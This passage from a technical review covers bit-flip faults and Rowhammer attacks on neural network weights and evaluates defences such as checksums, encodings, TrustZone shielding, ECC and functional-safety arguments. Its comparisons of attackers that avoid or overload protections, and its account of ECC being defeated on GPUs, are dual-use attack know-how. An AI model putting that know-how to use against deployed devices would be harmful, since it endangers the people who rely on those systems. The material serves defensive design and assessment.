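SAVE leaves the weights in ordinary memory and uses the small reliable area for the intermediate results most vulnerable to bit flips. Weights don't change during inference, so the software can check them against a clean copy, but new intermediate results have no earlier copy to compare with. Running the whole network in the reliable area made inference more than 1,000 times slower, because the device constantly had to move data in and out.

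While the graphics processor computes one layer, SAVE copies the previous layer's weights back to the main processor and compares them with the clean copy. If they differ, it restarts the computation from the damaged layer. SAVE checks every bit of every weight but protects intermediate results selectively. It ignores bit flips that would change an intermediate value by less than 0.00001. It also works out which bits must stay constant given a layer's possible range of outputs, and catches errors in those bits with a simple range check.

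SAVE increased the time per inference by about 8% on average, and by 10 to 15% in a test that included 16-bit and 8-bit models. It also used 20% more of the main processor's time and needed memory for a second copy of the model. In simulations, ResNet-50 with SAVE kept its accuracy after 4,096 bit flips at consecutive addresses, while three such flips reduced the unprotected network's accuracy to below 5%.

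Zheng and colleagues also flipped every bit of ResNet-18's FP32 weights, one at a time, and found that only about 12.6% of the flips affected accuracy. SAVE's quick analysis labelled 76.5% of the bits as safe, all correctly. This supports the case for selective protection against accidental errors, but bits that are safe to flip alone may not be safe when an attacker flips several together.

SAVE depends on the clean copy staying uncorrupted. On the Orin, the main processor and graphics processor share DRAM, so the copy needs ECC or some other protection of its own. The comparison could also miss a laser fault that lasts for only one read.

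### Moving layers to a more reliable accelerator

A device with more than one accelerator can run its sensitive layers on the most reliable one. AFarePart (Debnath and colleagues, December 2025) searches for a good assignment of layers to accelerators. It starts with 60 random assignments, then combines and alters the best ones over 60 rounds, scoring each assignment on speed, energy and accuracy lost to injected faults.

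The researchers compared it with CNNParted, an earlier tool that accounts for only speed and energy. The table shows simulated results with faults only in the weights.

| Network | Accuracy, CNNParted | Accuracy, AFarePart | Added time | Added energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 74.2% | 81.0% | 12% | 10% |
| SqueezeNet | 67.7% | 76.5% | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet-18 | 83.9% | 88.4% | 2% | 7% |

The paper's headline improvement of 27.7 percentage points is for AlexNet with faults in both its weights and its layer inputs. The overheads don't include the time or energy needed to send data between accelerators.

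These tests give little evidence about errors in the most harmful bits. Each of the lowest four bits in a 16-bit number had a 20% chance of flipping, which can move the number by at most 15 steps in a range of 65,536 values. Debnath and colleagues state that errors in the high-order bits cause drastic losses of accuracy and need other protection. A cheap device with only one accelerator couldn't use the method.

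### Storing exponent bits in their safer state

FeatherGuard, a DRAM encoding by Lee and colleagues, leaves the weights where they are and makes harmful bit flips less likely. Some DRAM cells store a 1 as charge, while others, called anti cells, store a 0 as charge. The top exponent bit of an FP32 weight is usually 0, which an anti cell stores as charge. If the charge leaks away, the bit becomes 1 and the weight becomes enormous. FeatherGuard inverts the bits stored in anti cells so that the usual 0 needs no charge.

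Lee and colleagues measured the highest bit error rate at which a network lost no more than 1% of its accuracy. With equal numbers of both kinds of cell, which they describe as typical, FeatherGuard tolerated an error rate 1,000 to 6,667 times as high as unprotected memory did. The rate was 100 to 4,000 times as high as with ZEM, an earlier encoding that also needs no extra storage.

The improvement was much smaller in memory without anti cells, at 1.5 to 23.3 times over no protection and 1.2 to 1.4 times over ZEM. A buyer therefore needs to know how the DRAM in a device stores its bits. The researchers chose unprotected memory as their baseline because low-power DRAM in edge devices usually lacks system-level ECC, but they didn't compare FeatherGuard with SECDED.

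FeatherGuard's circuit takes one clock cycle, draws 1.4 milliwatts and occupies 0.0003 square millimetres on a 7 nm process. This overhead is very small, but FeatherGuard neither detects nor corrects errors. It doesn't help when a fault adds charge to an empty cell, and its encoding of exponent bits doesn't help INT8 weights, which have none.

### Checking groups of weights

A checksum scheme divides the weights into groups, stores a short signature for each group and recomputes it while the device runs. Zheng and colleagues list RADAR, from 2021, among these schemes. An 8-bit signature for every 128 INT8 weights, for example, would add 0.8% to the weight memory. More elaborate checksums can also correct errors. According to Schmedding and colleagues, one called Structural Coding protects nearly all of ResNet-50's weights but adds 14.1% to memory use and 3.5% to run time.

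LIMA builds a mark into the weights instead of storing signatures, as Hosseini, Liu and colleagues describe in *Safeguarding the Intelligence of Neural Networks with Built-in Light-weight Integrity MArks (LIMA)*. The software adds up each group of INT8 weights, keeps the lowest eight bits of the sum and makes small changes to the weights until the top two of those bits match the bottom two. For example, a sum of 21 is 00010101, so the top two bits are 00 and the bottom two are 01. Lowering one weight by 1 makes the sum 20, or 00010100, and the pairs match. If a sign bit in the group later flips, the sum becomes 10010100 and the pairs no longer match.

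Adding the marks requires no retraining, and it lowered accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points in three image classifiers. To check the marks, the device feeds each layer a test input of ones and zeros, so its ordinary multipliers add up the weights. Hosseini and colleagues don't report how long the check takes. A full check has to read every weight, so on a device limited by memory speed it could take roughly as long as an inference.

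LIMA detected every attack by progressive bit search, but it didn't detect every flip. The figures below are for ResNet-18.

| Group size | Attacks detected | Individual flips detected |
|---|---|---|
| 7–9 weights | 100% | 90.2% |
| 32–49 weights | 100% | 77.5% |
| 128–147 weights | 100% | 70.5% |

An attack flips several bits, and detecting one flip is enough to raise the alarm. But if the device repairs only the groups that failed the check, it can leave up to about 30% of the flips in place. Accidental errors are harder to detect because they can occur in any bit. A flip in one of a weight's four middle bits triggers the alarm only if the change carries into the top two bits of the sum.

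An attacker who knows the groups can also choose flips whose effects on the mark cancel out. With large groups and up to two flips per memory page, this attack took about 105 flips, compared with 14 for an unprotected ResNet-18. With small groups, no such attack succeeded within the limit of 1,200 flips.

### Watching what the network computes

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the network's calculations instead of its stored weights. Performance counters added to the accelerator would record statistics about each layer's outputs, such as how many are close to zero, and a small on-chip classifier would compare them with statistics from normal runs. In principle, this can reveal damage that a check on stored weights would miss, including a corrupted scale factor or a fault that lasts only while the processor reads a weight.

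BARE-AI identified attacks with up to 98% accuracy in image networks and 74 to 95% in language models. When attackers knew which statistics it used and tried to keep them normal, accuracy was still at least 93.8%. BARE-AI adds less than 4% to chip area, less than 3% to energy use and about 10% to the time per inference.

However, the detection results and the hardware overhead come from different classifiers. The researchers measured detection in software on a graphics card, using three classifiers that vote, but replaced these with a network of 28 neurons for the chip design. It is therefore unclear how well this network would detect attacks.

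False alarms could also be a problem because the statistics vary with the input. If a device makes ten inferences a second and 1% of normal ones trigger an alarm, it will raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. Checksums on stored weights don't have this problem because the weights don't change with the input.

### After an alarm

The safest repair is usually to reload the weights from a clean copy.

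| Response | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reload the whole model | also repairs flips that the check missed | slow, and needs a clean copy |
| Reload the damaged group | fast | leaves undetected flips in other groups |
| Set the group to zero | needs no copy | also removes the group's healthy weights |
| Reset unusual weights to the layer's average | needs only two stored numbers per layer | can miss flipped weights and alter healthy ones |
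| Stop | prevents further wrong outputs | the device no longer does its job |

Reloading a 25.6 MB model from flash at 20 MB per second would take 1.3 seconds, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 18 metres. Reloading one small group of weights takes almost no time. If the model runs directly from flash and the flipped bit is in flash, the device needs a second copy or has to download one. Reloading can't repair a permanently faulty memory cell, so the alarm will return unless the software moves the weights elsewhere.

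Zeroing a group can work well because most weights are already close to zero. In Hosseini and colleagues' tests with the smallest groups, it restored ResNet-18's accuracy to as much as 68.96%, compared with 69.12% before the attack. It would probably work poorly for large groups, or for biases and scale factors. A scale factor of zero would erase a whole layer's output.

BARE-AI checks for layers with unusual outputs and resets any weight in them that is too far from the layer's average. This restored image networks to nearly their original accuracy but only partly repaired language models. The rule is less suitable for INT8, where a sign flip can turn 127 into −1. The repair would miss this error because −1 is a typical weight value, and it might reset a correct weight of 120.

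Stopping is safe for a device that can wait, such as a sensor that takes hourly readings. Stopping is also the usual response when SECDED finds two flips, but Schmedding and colleagues advise against it in safety-critical systems. A vehicle would need a simpler backup system that can at least slow it down.

### The harm done before detection

If a device makes r inferences a second and checks its weights every T seconds, a flip at a random moment affects rT/2 inferences on average and rT at most. For example, a camera that processes 30 pictures a second and checks its weights once a minute could use a damaged weight for 900 pictures on average and 1,800 at most. An attacker who can time the flip to just after a check will affect close to the maximum number of inferences.

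Spreading the checks out shortens the delay. If the camera checks a different 1% of the weights after every picture, it finds a detectable flip within 100 pictures and adds about 1% to memory traffic. It could also check the most critical 1% after every picture, for a total of about 2%. This would be a sensible use of a ranking, because a critical weight that the ranking missed would still be checked every 100 pictures, whereas Aspis leaves such a weight unprotected.

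A delay in detecting altered weights matters most when outputs have immediate effects. A camera that counts visitors can discard its recent results after an alarm, but a vehicle can't undo a turn. Holding each output until the check finishes limits this harm but delays every decision.

### Shielding weights to keep them secret

A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor that ordinary software can't read or change. On many edge devices, this is Arm's TrustZone, which divides the system into a normal world and a secure world. TrustZone can stop malicious software in the normal world from altering the shielded weights, which memory codes can't do. But it doesn't repair bit flips, so shielded weights in DRAM still need ECC or a check.

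Secure memory is usually too small for a whole network. DarkneTZ, an earlier system, works backwards from the last layer and shields as many complete layers as fit. *SelTZ* (2024) instead shields part of each selected layer. It divides the layer's weights between the secure world and the normal world. Each computes part of the result, and the secure world adds the parts. Suppose an output has weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the inputs are 2 and 5. The secure world computes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, the normal world computes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the total is 2.3.

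SelTZ is mainly a defence against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in the training data. It reduced the success rate of these attacks from over 90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. It was also up to 7.3 times faster than the existing approach and used up to 71% less memory. These results don't show how well it would stop someone from copying the model.

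A ranking by fault damage is a poor guide to which weights to keep secret, because the weights that do the most harm when changed may not be the hardest for a thief to replace. Early layers of image networks often detect edges and other simple patterns, as they do in many public models. A fault in these layers can ruin the network, but a thief may be able to substitute layers from a public model and retrain them a little. Later layers usually depend more on the maker's own data, so they may be harder to replace even if they tolerate faults better.

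The two goals can lead to protecting different layers. After the outputs it must always protect, SelTZ favours layers close to the end of the network. In a 20-layer network, a layer two steps from the output scores 0.9 and one 18 steps away scores 0.1. By contrast, the fault rankings for VGG19 and Inception v3 put most of the critical weights near the beginning. Within a layer, SelTZ can select weights by size, but a large weight isn't necessarily hard to work out.

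Partial shielding can also let a thief work out the hidden weights from a layer's inputs and outputs. In the example above, a thief who sees the inputs and the total of 2.3 can subtract the normal world's 0.5 and divide the remaining 1.8 by 2 to get the secret weight, 0.9. If an output depends on 100 hidden weights, 100 sufficiently different inputs are enough to find them all. SelTZ prevents this by keeping the combined outputs in the secure world. But the normal world needs those outputs, after simple processing, as inputs for its share of the next layer. Any design that passes them to the normal world gives the thief much of the information needed to find the weights.

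## Attackers who work around the protected part

A thief can steal shielded weights without breaking the shield by recovering them from a layer's outputs. An attacker who flips bits can similarly avoid a code or a list of guarded weights by choosing other bits. Such protection helps only to the extent that it reduces the damage an attacker can do by flipping those other bits.

### The damage that remains

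Let P be the set of guarded bits and k the number of bits an attacker can flip. If D(S) is the damage from flipping all the bits in a set S together, the *residual damage* is

R(P, k) = the largest D(S) for any set S of at most k unguarded bits

Protecting one more bit cannot raise this number, but it may not lower it. Suppose a network has only five bits, and flipping each one alone does the following damage, in arbitrary units.

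| Bit | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage alone | 40 | 30 | 12 | 10 | 6 |

The attacker can flip two bits. The damage from two flips adds up for every pair except two. Flips in A and B partly cancel, doing 45 units of damage instead of 70, while flips in C and D reinforce each other, doing 48 instead of 22.

| Guarded bits | Worst two flips left | Residual damage |
|---|---|---|
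| None | A and C | 52 |
| A | C and D | 48 |
| A and B | C and D | 48 |
| A and C | B and D | 40 |
| A, B and C | D and E | 16 |

A and B rank highest, and guarding both cuts the average damage from one random flip by 71%. But the damage from the worst attack falls only from 52 to 48, because the attacker targets C and D instead. Guarding A and C works better, even though C ranks third.

Real networks have interactions like these. In RegNet-Y 16GF, an image classifier, Galil and colleagues found that six chosen sign flips removed 74.2% of accuracy, while adding a seventh in the same kernel reduced the accuracy loss to 66.5%. Real networks are also too large for anyone to test every combination of flips. ResNet-18's 93.5 million weight bits form more than four quadrillion pairs. An attack that searches for harmful flips therefore gives only a lower limit on the residual damage.

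### Three kinds of attacker

An *unaware* attacker chooses which bits to flip as if the device had no protection. An *avoiding* attacker knows which bits the device guards and flips only the others, so R is the worst this attacker can do. An *overloading* attacker targets the guarded bits and puts more errors into a codeword, or a set of copies, than the device can correct.

If the device in the example guards A and B, an unaware attacker still flips A and C. The device repairs A, leaving 12 units of damage. An avoiding attacker flips C and D and does 48 units of damage, so a test with an unaware attacker would reveal only a quarter of the residual damage.

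Overloading takes extra flips. If the device keeps three copies of A, changing the majority takes two flips and does 40 units of damage, less than flipping C and D would do. But with four flips, the attacker can overload A and also flip C and D, doing 88 units of damage, compared with 54 for flipping every unguarded bit.

Many published tests cover only random faults or attackers who don't know about the protection. For example, in *DeepNcode*, Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) chose weight changes by attacking unprotected networks, then counted how many bit flips the same changes would take under their encoding.

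| Defence | Faults or attackers in its own tests |
|---|---|
| Aspis, spare copies of weights | random faults, and faults in weights it had copied |
| Guan and colleagues' code in spare bits | random faults |
| Weight scaling | random faults |
| DeepNcode | unaware attackers |
| Galil and colleagues' list of guarded weights | progressive bit search, which may or may not have skipped guarded weights |
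| SANAI | unaware and overloading attackers |
| LIMA checksums | unaware attackers, and one whose flips cancel out in the checksum |
| BARE-AI monitoring | unaware attackers, and some who tried to keep the statistics normal |

Attackers who work around the protected part matter most for schemes that guard only part of a model, such as Aspis and SANAI, but none of these tests clearly includes such an attacker.

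### Getting past DeepNcode

DeepNcode encodes every integer weight, so an attacker can't get around it by targeting unprotected weights. It stores each 8-bit weight as a 12- to 14-bit codeword and each 4-bit weight as a 7- to 9-bit codeword. Any two valid codewords differ in at least three bits. Integers that differ only in the sign bit get codewords especially far apart, because about 80% of the weight changes in attacks on 8-bit networks involved that bit. For example, changing −1 (1111) to 7 (0111) takes one bit flip in ordinary 4-bit storage but seven under the 7-bit code.

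Velčický and colleagues counted bit flips in 7,500 attacks on image classifiers. On average, the code multiplied the number of flips an attack needed by 11.3 to 12.4 for 8-bit networks and by 6.6 to 7.6 for 4-bit ones. For example, progressive bit search on an 8-bit ResNet-20 needed 223 flips instead of 19. The code increases the memory needed for 8-bit weights by 50 to 75%, at least four times the usual overhead of SECDED.

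An attacker who knows the code can choose changes that need fewer bit flips. Under the 7-bit code, changing −1 to 6 takes only three flips and moves the weight almost as far as changing it to 7. If the decoder replaces invalid patterns with the nearest valid codeword, two flips are enough because the decoder makes the third. This reduces the margin for this weight from sevenfold to twofold.

Galil and colleagues tested a similar idea. Their attacker doesn't know the codewords but can see the decoded values. The attacker looks for the nearest codeword whose value has the opposite sign. They report that their attacks fully or largely bypassed the defences they tested, but they give no flip counts or accuracies for DeepNcode. They also describe DeepNcode as a code for floating-point weights, although it encodes integers. The weakness is real, but their test doesn't show how much harder the code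 still makes the attack. Under the 12-bit code, changing a weight never takes more than 12 flips, so an attacker could ruin a network that depends on two critical weights with at most 24 flips.

### Why scaling can't undo a change of sign

In weight scaling, Fuengfusin and Tamukoh multiply each layer's weights by a constant c before storing them and divide by c after reading them. If a fault adds an error e to the stored number, the weight is off by only e/c. This works well against random faults. With one bit in 10,000 wrong, an 8-bit fixed-point ResNet-50 was 68.8% accurate when the largest weights were scaled close to 2, and 14.4% accurate when they were scaled to only 1.

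In floating point, a sign flip multiplies the stored number by −1 instead of adding a fixed error. With a scaling factor of c = 10, the device stores a weight of 0.05 as 0.5. The flip changes this to −0.5, and dividing by 10 gives −0.05, the same result as without scaling. Galil and colleagues report that scaling left the damage from their attack unchanged, but again give no figures.

The argument doesn't apply to two's complement, where flipping the sign bit does add a fixed error. Suppose each integer step represents 0.01. Without scaling, a weight of 0.05 is stored as 5, and the flip changes it to −123, an error of 1.28. With c = 10, the device stores 50, which becomes −78, or −0.078 after the division, so the error is only 0.128. But an ordinary INT8 model already has a scale factor that spreads its weights over most of the available range, which leaves little room for extra scaling.

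The choice of attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is. An earlier study found that progressive bit search needed 28 flips on ResNet-20, but 541 when the weights were stored as single bits. When Galil and colleagues attacked a single-bit version of ResNet-18 with their size ranking, five flips removed 90% of its accuracy. The networks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is very large.

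### Attacks that need no weights

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* gives good reason to doubt that a maker can stop an attacker who works around the protected part by keeping the weights, or the list of guarded ones, secret. Its attack, CoarseHammer, needs the network's design (its operations and the size and number format of each block of values) but not the weights, gradients or any test data. Like the attack that Abumandour simulated, it targets the high-precision values, such as biases, and can use a flip in any of their bits.

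Tests of CoarseHammer covered six small image and speech networks and four language models. When every flip landed in the target values, CoarseHammer reduced the models to guessing in 81.5 to 100% of runs, and the median successful run took at most 24 flips. By contrast, 64 flips spread at random over all the stored values left the median accuracy of most models almost unchanged.

DRAM with few weak cells protects much better against attacks on individually chosen weights than against less selective attacks. In simulated DRAM where only one cell in 100 million could flip, CoarseHammer succeeded in up to 84% of runs, while progressive bit search and two related attacks never succeeded. With so few weak cells, an attacker who needs one particular bit has about a 0.3% chance of finding a suitable cell, compared with about 95% or better for an attacker who can use any bit in the target values.

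On a real server with DDR4 memory, the attack brought the median accuracy of all ten models to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing. Changing the weights didn't reliably stop the attack. The researchers fine-tuned the six smaller networks for 50 rounds while flipping up to four bits per round. Accuracy fell to the level of random guessing in every run for four of the networks, in 92% of runs for ResNet-18 and in 44% for ResNet-50.

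Two existing defences did little against CoarseHammer. Ranger, which limits layer outputs, did not change the attack's success rate in the six smaller networks, which use INT8. Aegis adds extra classifiers inside the network and takes each answer from a randomly chosen one. It can make progressive bit search need up to 38 times as many flips, but it raised CoarseHammer's median for ResNet-18 only from four flips to six, because the damaged early layers feed nearly all of the classifiers.

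The researchers also argue that several other defences, including the RADAR checksums and Guan and colleagues' code in spare bits, would fail because they protect only the quantised weights. They didn't test this, but a code that doesn't cover the biases can't repair them.

Keeping the ranking secret adds little if the attacker has the weights, because Galil and colleagues' size ranking involves no randomness and anyone with the same weights can recompute it. Secret weights are harder to get around, but many edge devices run fine-tuned versions of public models. The CoarseHammer paper cites another attack, Invisible Hands, in which the attacker ranks the weights of a public language model and flips the corresponding bits in a private model of the same design.

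CoarseHammer targets biases and other high-precision values, which are small enough to guard completely. Even in the language models, they make up less than 0.04% of the stored bits. Once a device guards them, an attacker has to turn to the quantised weights, where random flips do little harm and knowing the values helps again. Keeping the weights secret is therefore more useful after the maker has protected the high-precision values.

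### Error correction on graphics cards

In 2025, *GPUHammer* reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000 workstation model. The card's recommended error-correcting code (ECC) was off. Tests of four memory banks produced only eight flips, but one flip in the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight was enough to cut accuracy by 56 to 80% in five image classifiers.

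NVIDIA recommended turning on ECC to counter Rowhammer. In a July 2025 notice quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), the company said that system-level ECC mitigates the problem. On these cards, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%.

A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from the same university, reported between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards with ECC off, compared with 16 in the earlier work. Across the four cards, 387 pairs and two triples of flips landed within 16 bytes, the amount of data that each codeword on these cards appears to protect.

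The researchers then turned on ECC in an A6000 and attacked four memory banks for about a day each. They recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one triple bit flip that it corrected wrongly without stopping the program. Each detected error shut down everything running on the card until a reset, so ECC mostly replaced silent corruption with crashes.

Detection also came too late to prevent all harm, because programs on the card could keep using the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds. The researchers used both kinds of error to take control of the host computer. These attacks corrupted the tables the card uses to locate data, not model weights. However, an attacker who controls the host can also change weights with ordinary writes, which ECC doesn't prevent.

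Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about the problem in April 2026. The company issued a new security notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. The guidance covers NVIDIA's systems-on-chip as well as its graphics processors, according to a bulletin from OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium. The Hacker News reports that the researchers advise owners not to share a card between customers, to watch its error counters and to restrict untrusted programs.

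### What this means for edge memory

These results show that SECDED can't be relied on to stop an attacker who can cause enough flips, but they don't establish how many flips an attacker could cause in a particular edge device's memory. The four vulnerable cards use GDDR6, while edge devices usually keep weights in low-power DRAM, on-chip SRAM or flash. Even among graphics cards, Lin and colleagues found no flips on the newer GDDR6 models they tried, or on cards with two other types of memory.

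There is separate evidence that low-power DRAM is vulnerable to Rowhammer, including the flips that Plin and colleagues reported on a Raspberry Pi 4. How often two or three flips land in the same codeword is important but unknown, and depends partly on the codeword's length. On the most vulnerable card, increasing the group size from 16 to 32 bytes roughly doubled the number of double flips, from 306 to 621. The 8-byte codewords in Texas Instruments' edge processors would probably have about half as many double flips as 16-byte codewords in the same memory.

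The attacker also has to run a program on the device. This is easy on a shared server and may be possible on an edge computer that accepts third-party software. On a camera that runs only its maker's code, the attacker would need to break in first or cause faults physically, which the graphics-card experiments don't cover. CoarseHammer's real-world test has the same limits. Three of its networks are small enough for microcontrollers, but the test ran them on a server.

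### Is a higher attack cost worth buying?

A defence can be useful even if some attacks get past it. The attack on the A6000 caused roughly 57,000 flips in four banks with ECC off, but with ECC on, only 95 errors exceeded what the code could correct. Causing extra flips also takes time, which gives a periodic check more chance to find the damage, and stray flips may crash the program and reveal the attack.

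Raising the number of bit flips an attack needs is especially valuable when a maker sells many identical devices. An attacker can work out once which weights cause harm when changed, then use that list on every device with the same model. But weak memory cells differ from chip to chip, so a Rowhammer attacker has to find them again on each device. A code that multiplies the number of flips needed makes this repeated work harder.

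Making an attack harder helps only if the attacker has no easier route. DeepNcode may raise the number of flips needed to attack ResNet-20's weights from 19 to 223, but it encodes only the integer weights. CoarseHammer's median of four flips for ResNet-18 suggests that an attacker would target the biases instead if they remain unguarded. Guarding a short list of weights has the same problem when an attacker can do damage through many others, as in MobileNet-V2, which still lost 44% of its accuracy with 1% of its weights guarded. A designer should therefore estimate the effort each route requires, including attacks on program code and ordinary writes by malicious software, and protect the easiest route first.

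## Using worst-case analysis to justify a design

A designer who has chosen a protection scheme must still show that it makes the device safe enough. To do this, the designer states which faults the device may suffer, measures the harm they do, sets a limit on that harm, compares protections against the limit, and repeats the measurement with the chosen protection in place. The designer weights the harm from each accidental fault by its probability, but does not do this for attacks, because an attacker picks the most harmful bits within reach.

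| Step | Random faults | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Faults considered | how often each kind of error occurs | which bits an attacker can reach, and how many |
| Harm | share of sampled faults that are dangerous | the worst set of flips |
| Limit | dangerous failures per billion hours | greatest acceptable loss for that many flips |
| Comparison | failures left for each unit of overhead | worst damage left for each unit of overhead |
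| Final test | a fresh random sample | a fresh search by an attacker who knows the protection |

The measure of harm has to fit the device's purpose. A camera that counts visitors can lose a few percentage points of accuracy, but a vehicle camera that stops recognising pedestrians is dangerous even if its average accuracy hardly changes. A chip that must run many models needs a limit strict enough for the least tolerant of them. AMD's team used this approach to decide how many low-order bits could be left unprotected.

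### A worked example with random faults

Suppose a device keeps its INT8 weights in 8 Mbit (1 MB) of memory, and each megabit suffers 1,000 random flips per billion hours (1,000 FIT). The whole memory then has a rate of 8,000 FIT, or one flip in about 14 years of operation. Suppose also that 1% of the bits are critical, meaning that a single flip makes the device behave dangerously. Those bits account for 80 FIT. If the limit is 10 FIT, the protection has to handle 70 of the 80:

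(80 − 10) / 80 = 87.5%

In a million devices that run constantly, this would reduce dangerous failures from about 700 a year to 88.

To compare protections, the designer needs to know where the critical bits are. Suppose 75% are sign bits and 19% are one position below the sign bit, the same shares as in the squared estimate of harm for INT8. The table assumes SECDED codewords that each protect 64 data bits from the same bit plane.

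| Protected bits | Extra storage | Critical faults handled | FIT left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 80 |
| Sign bits | 1.6% | 75% | 20 |
| Top two bits | 3.1% | 94% | 5 |
| All bits | 12.5% | nearly 100% | close to 0 |

Protecting the top two bits meets the limit with a quarter of the storage that full SECDED needs, but protecting only the sign bits does not meet it.

The margin is smaller than it looks because the 1% is an estimate. If 10 of 1,000 random test flips were dangerous, the true share could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. At 1.8%, the critical bits account for about 146 FIT, and the protection has to handle 93% of their faults, which protecting the top two bits would only just achieve.

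To show with 95% confidence that a scheme handles at least 87.5% of critical faults, the final test needs 23 critical faults if the scheme handles all of them, or 37 if it misses one. When only 1% of flips are critical, finding 23 takes about 2,300 random flips. These must be different flips from the ones used to design the scheme, because a scheme will do well on the sample it was built around. If memory errors can occur in bursts, the test must include bursts too.

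### Why the sum says nothing about an attacker

In this device, the critical 1% of bits amounts to 80,000, so handling 87.5% of critical faults can leave 10,000 critical bits unprotected. A random flip hits one of these about once in 100 million hours, which is the 10 FIT in the calculation. An attacker who can choose which bit to flip needs only one unprotected critical bit, and protecting 99.99% of the critical bits would still leave eight.

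Protecting every critical bit would stop attacks that flip a single bit, but flipping several bits that are harmless alone can still do damage. Adding an estimated attack rate to the total fault rate doesn't help either, because attackers, unlike radiation, change targets when a designer protects the sign bits.

The argument about attacks therefore needs its own limits on what the attacker can do and how far accuracy may fall. A designer might assume that an attacker can flip up to ten bits in DRAM but can't change the program, and require that accuracy never falls by more than five percentage points. The evidence then has to cover both the damage that remains despite the protection and attacks that, like GPUThor, put more flips in one codeword than the error-correcting code can handle.

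### What functional-safety standards require

ISO 26262 grades a vehicle's safety functions from ASIL A to ASIL D (the strictest) according to how badly a failure could hurt people, how often the vehicle is in situations where that could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. For random hardware failures, the standard limits the rate of dangerous failures and sets a minimum share of faults that must be harmless or handled. These are the commonly quoted targets; the standard gives the exact conditions.

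| Level | Dangerous failures | Faults that are harmless or handled |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | below 100 FIT | at least 90% |
| ASIL C | below 100 FIT | at least 97% |
| ASIL D | below 10 FIT | at least 99% |

The failure limit covers all the hardware behind a safety function, including the sensor, processor and power supply, so the weight memory gets only part of it. If the memory's share of a 10 FIT limit is 1 FIT, the device in the example has to handle 98.75% of its critical faults instead of 87.5%.

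Unlike diagnostic coverage, the percentage in the last column includes harmless faults. In the example, harmless faults account for 7,920 of the unprotected device's 8,000 FIT, so it reaches 99% without any protection. Its diagnostic coverage is zero, and its 80 FIT of dangerous failures is eight times the ASIL D limit. A designer who quotes only the percentage could make an unprotected memory look acceptable. Claiming 99% also requires convincing an assessor that 99% of the flips are harmless.

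Another target covers hidden faults in the protection itself. If an ECC decoder breaks, the device may work normally until a bit in a weight flips, so the decoder needs regular tests. ISO 26262 doesn't cover deliberate attacks, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity.

### A safety case for image classifiers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, built part of one around range restriction, the method behind Ranger, which replaces any intermediate result outside the range seen in normal use. The argument estimates risk as follows:

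P<sub>loss</sub> = P<sub>failure</sub> × [(1 − P<sub>detection</sub>) + (1 − P<sub>mitigation</sub>)]

Risk = the sum of P<sub>loss</sub> × severity over all types of fault

If the device detects 99% of faults and mitigates 99% of those, the formula puts losses at 2% of faults, close to the exact 1.99%. The formula doesn't work when protection is weak, because with no detection or mitigation it gives two losses per fault, which is impossible.

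To measure detection, the researchers flipped random bits in ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet, all in FP32, in ten rounds of 10,000 faults. Between 1.8% and 2.4% of single flips in the weights silently turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The range check detected 98.9% to 99.7% of these errors, nearly all of which came from flips in the top exponent bit.

The next tests compared ways of replacing values outside the range. With ten flips in the sign and exponent bits of the weights, at least half of the previously correct answers became wrong. Setting the out-of-range values to zero reduced that share to about 1% or less. Ranger, which resets such values to the nearest limit, gave much weaker protection, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet.

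Geissler and colleagues measured the severity of errors in a ResNet-50 trained on traffic-camera pictures. They divided its 11 classes into vulnerable road users, other road users and background, and counted an error as critical if it moved an object into a less vulnerable group, such as mistaking a pedestrian for background. Mistaking a car for a truck did not count as critical. The most frequent critical error from weight faults was mistaking a pedestrian for a car, and setting out-of-range values to zero prevented over 99% of those cases. Range restriction reduced critical errors at least as much as errors overall, so the remaining errors were no more dangerous on average than those in the unprotected model.

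This is a good model for connecting bit flips to physical danger, but it doesn't show that a device meets a failure-rate target. It treats the probability of a fault as a fixed property of the hardware and gives no value for it. ResNet-50's FP32 weights take up about 820 Mbit. At 1,000 FIT per megabit, and with 1.8% of flips causing a wrong answer, the rate of wrong answers would be nearly 15,000 FIT. A 50-fold reduction would leave about 300 FIT. Not every wrong answer is dangerous, but the rate of dangerous ones could still be far above 10 FIT.

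The argument also assumes that the device can recover when a fault produces an infinite or invalid number. With ten weight faults, such numbers still appeared in 22% of VGG-16 runs and 26% of AlexNet runs. The paper suggests a backup system or running the network again, but a second run would use the same damaged weights unless the device reloaded them first.

The numbers also don't carry over to INT8 devices, where range restriction is unlikely to help.

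### Searching for harm and proving its absence

An attack search gives only a lower limit on the worst harm, because a better search might find a more harmful attack. Formal verification gives an upper limit by proving mathematically that no fault of a specified kind can do more than a certain amount of harm.

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes BFAVerifier, the first tool for worst-case analysis of bit flips. It tests whether flips in any one weight or bias can change a network's answer on a given input. The naive method of checking each possible fault separately soon takes too long, because each 8-bit weight can change in 162 ways if up to four of its bits flip.

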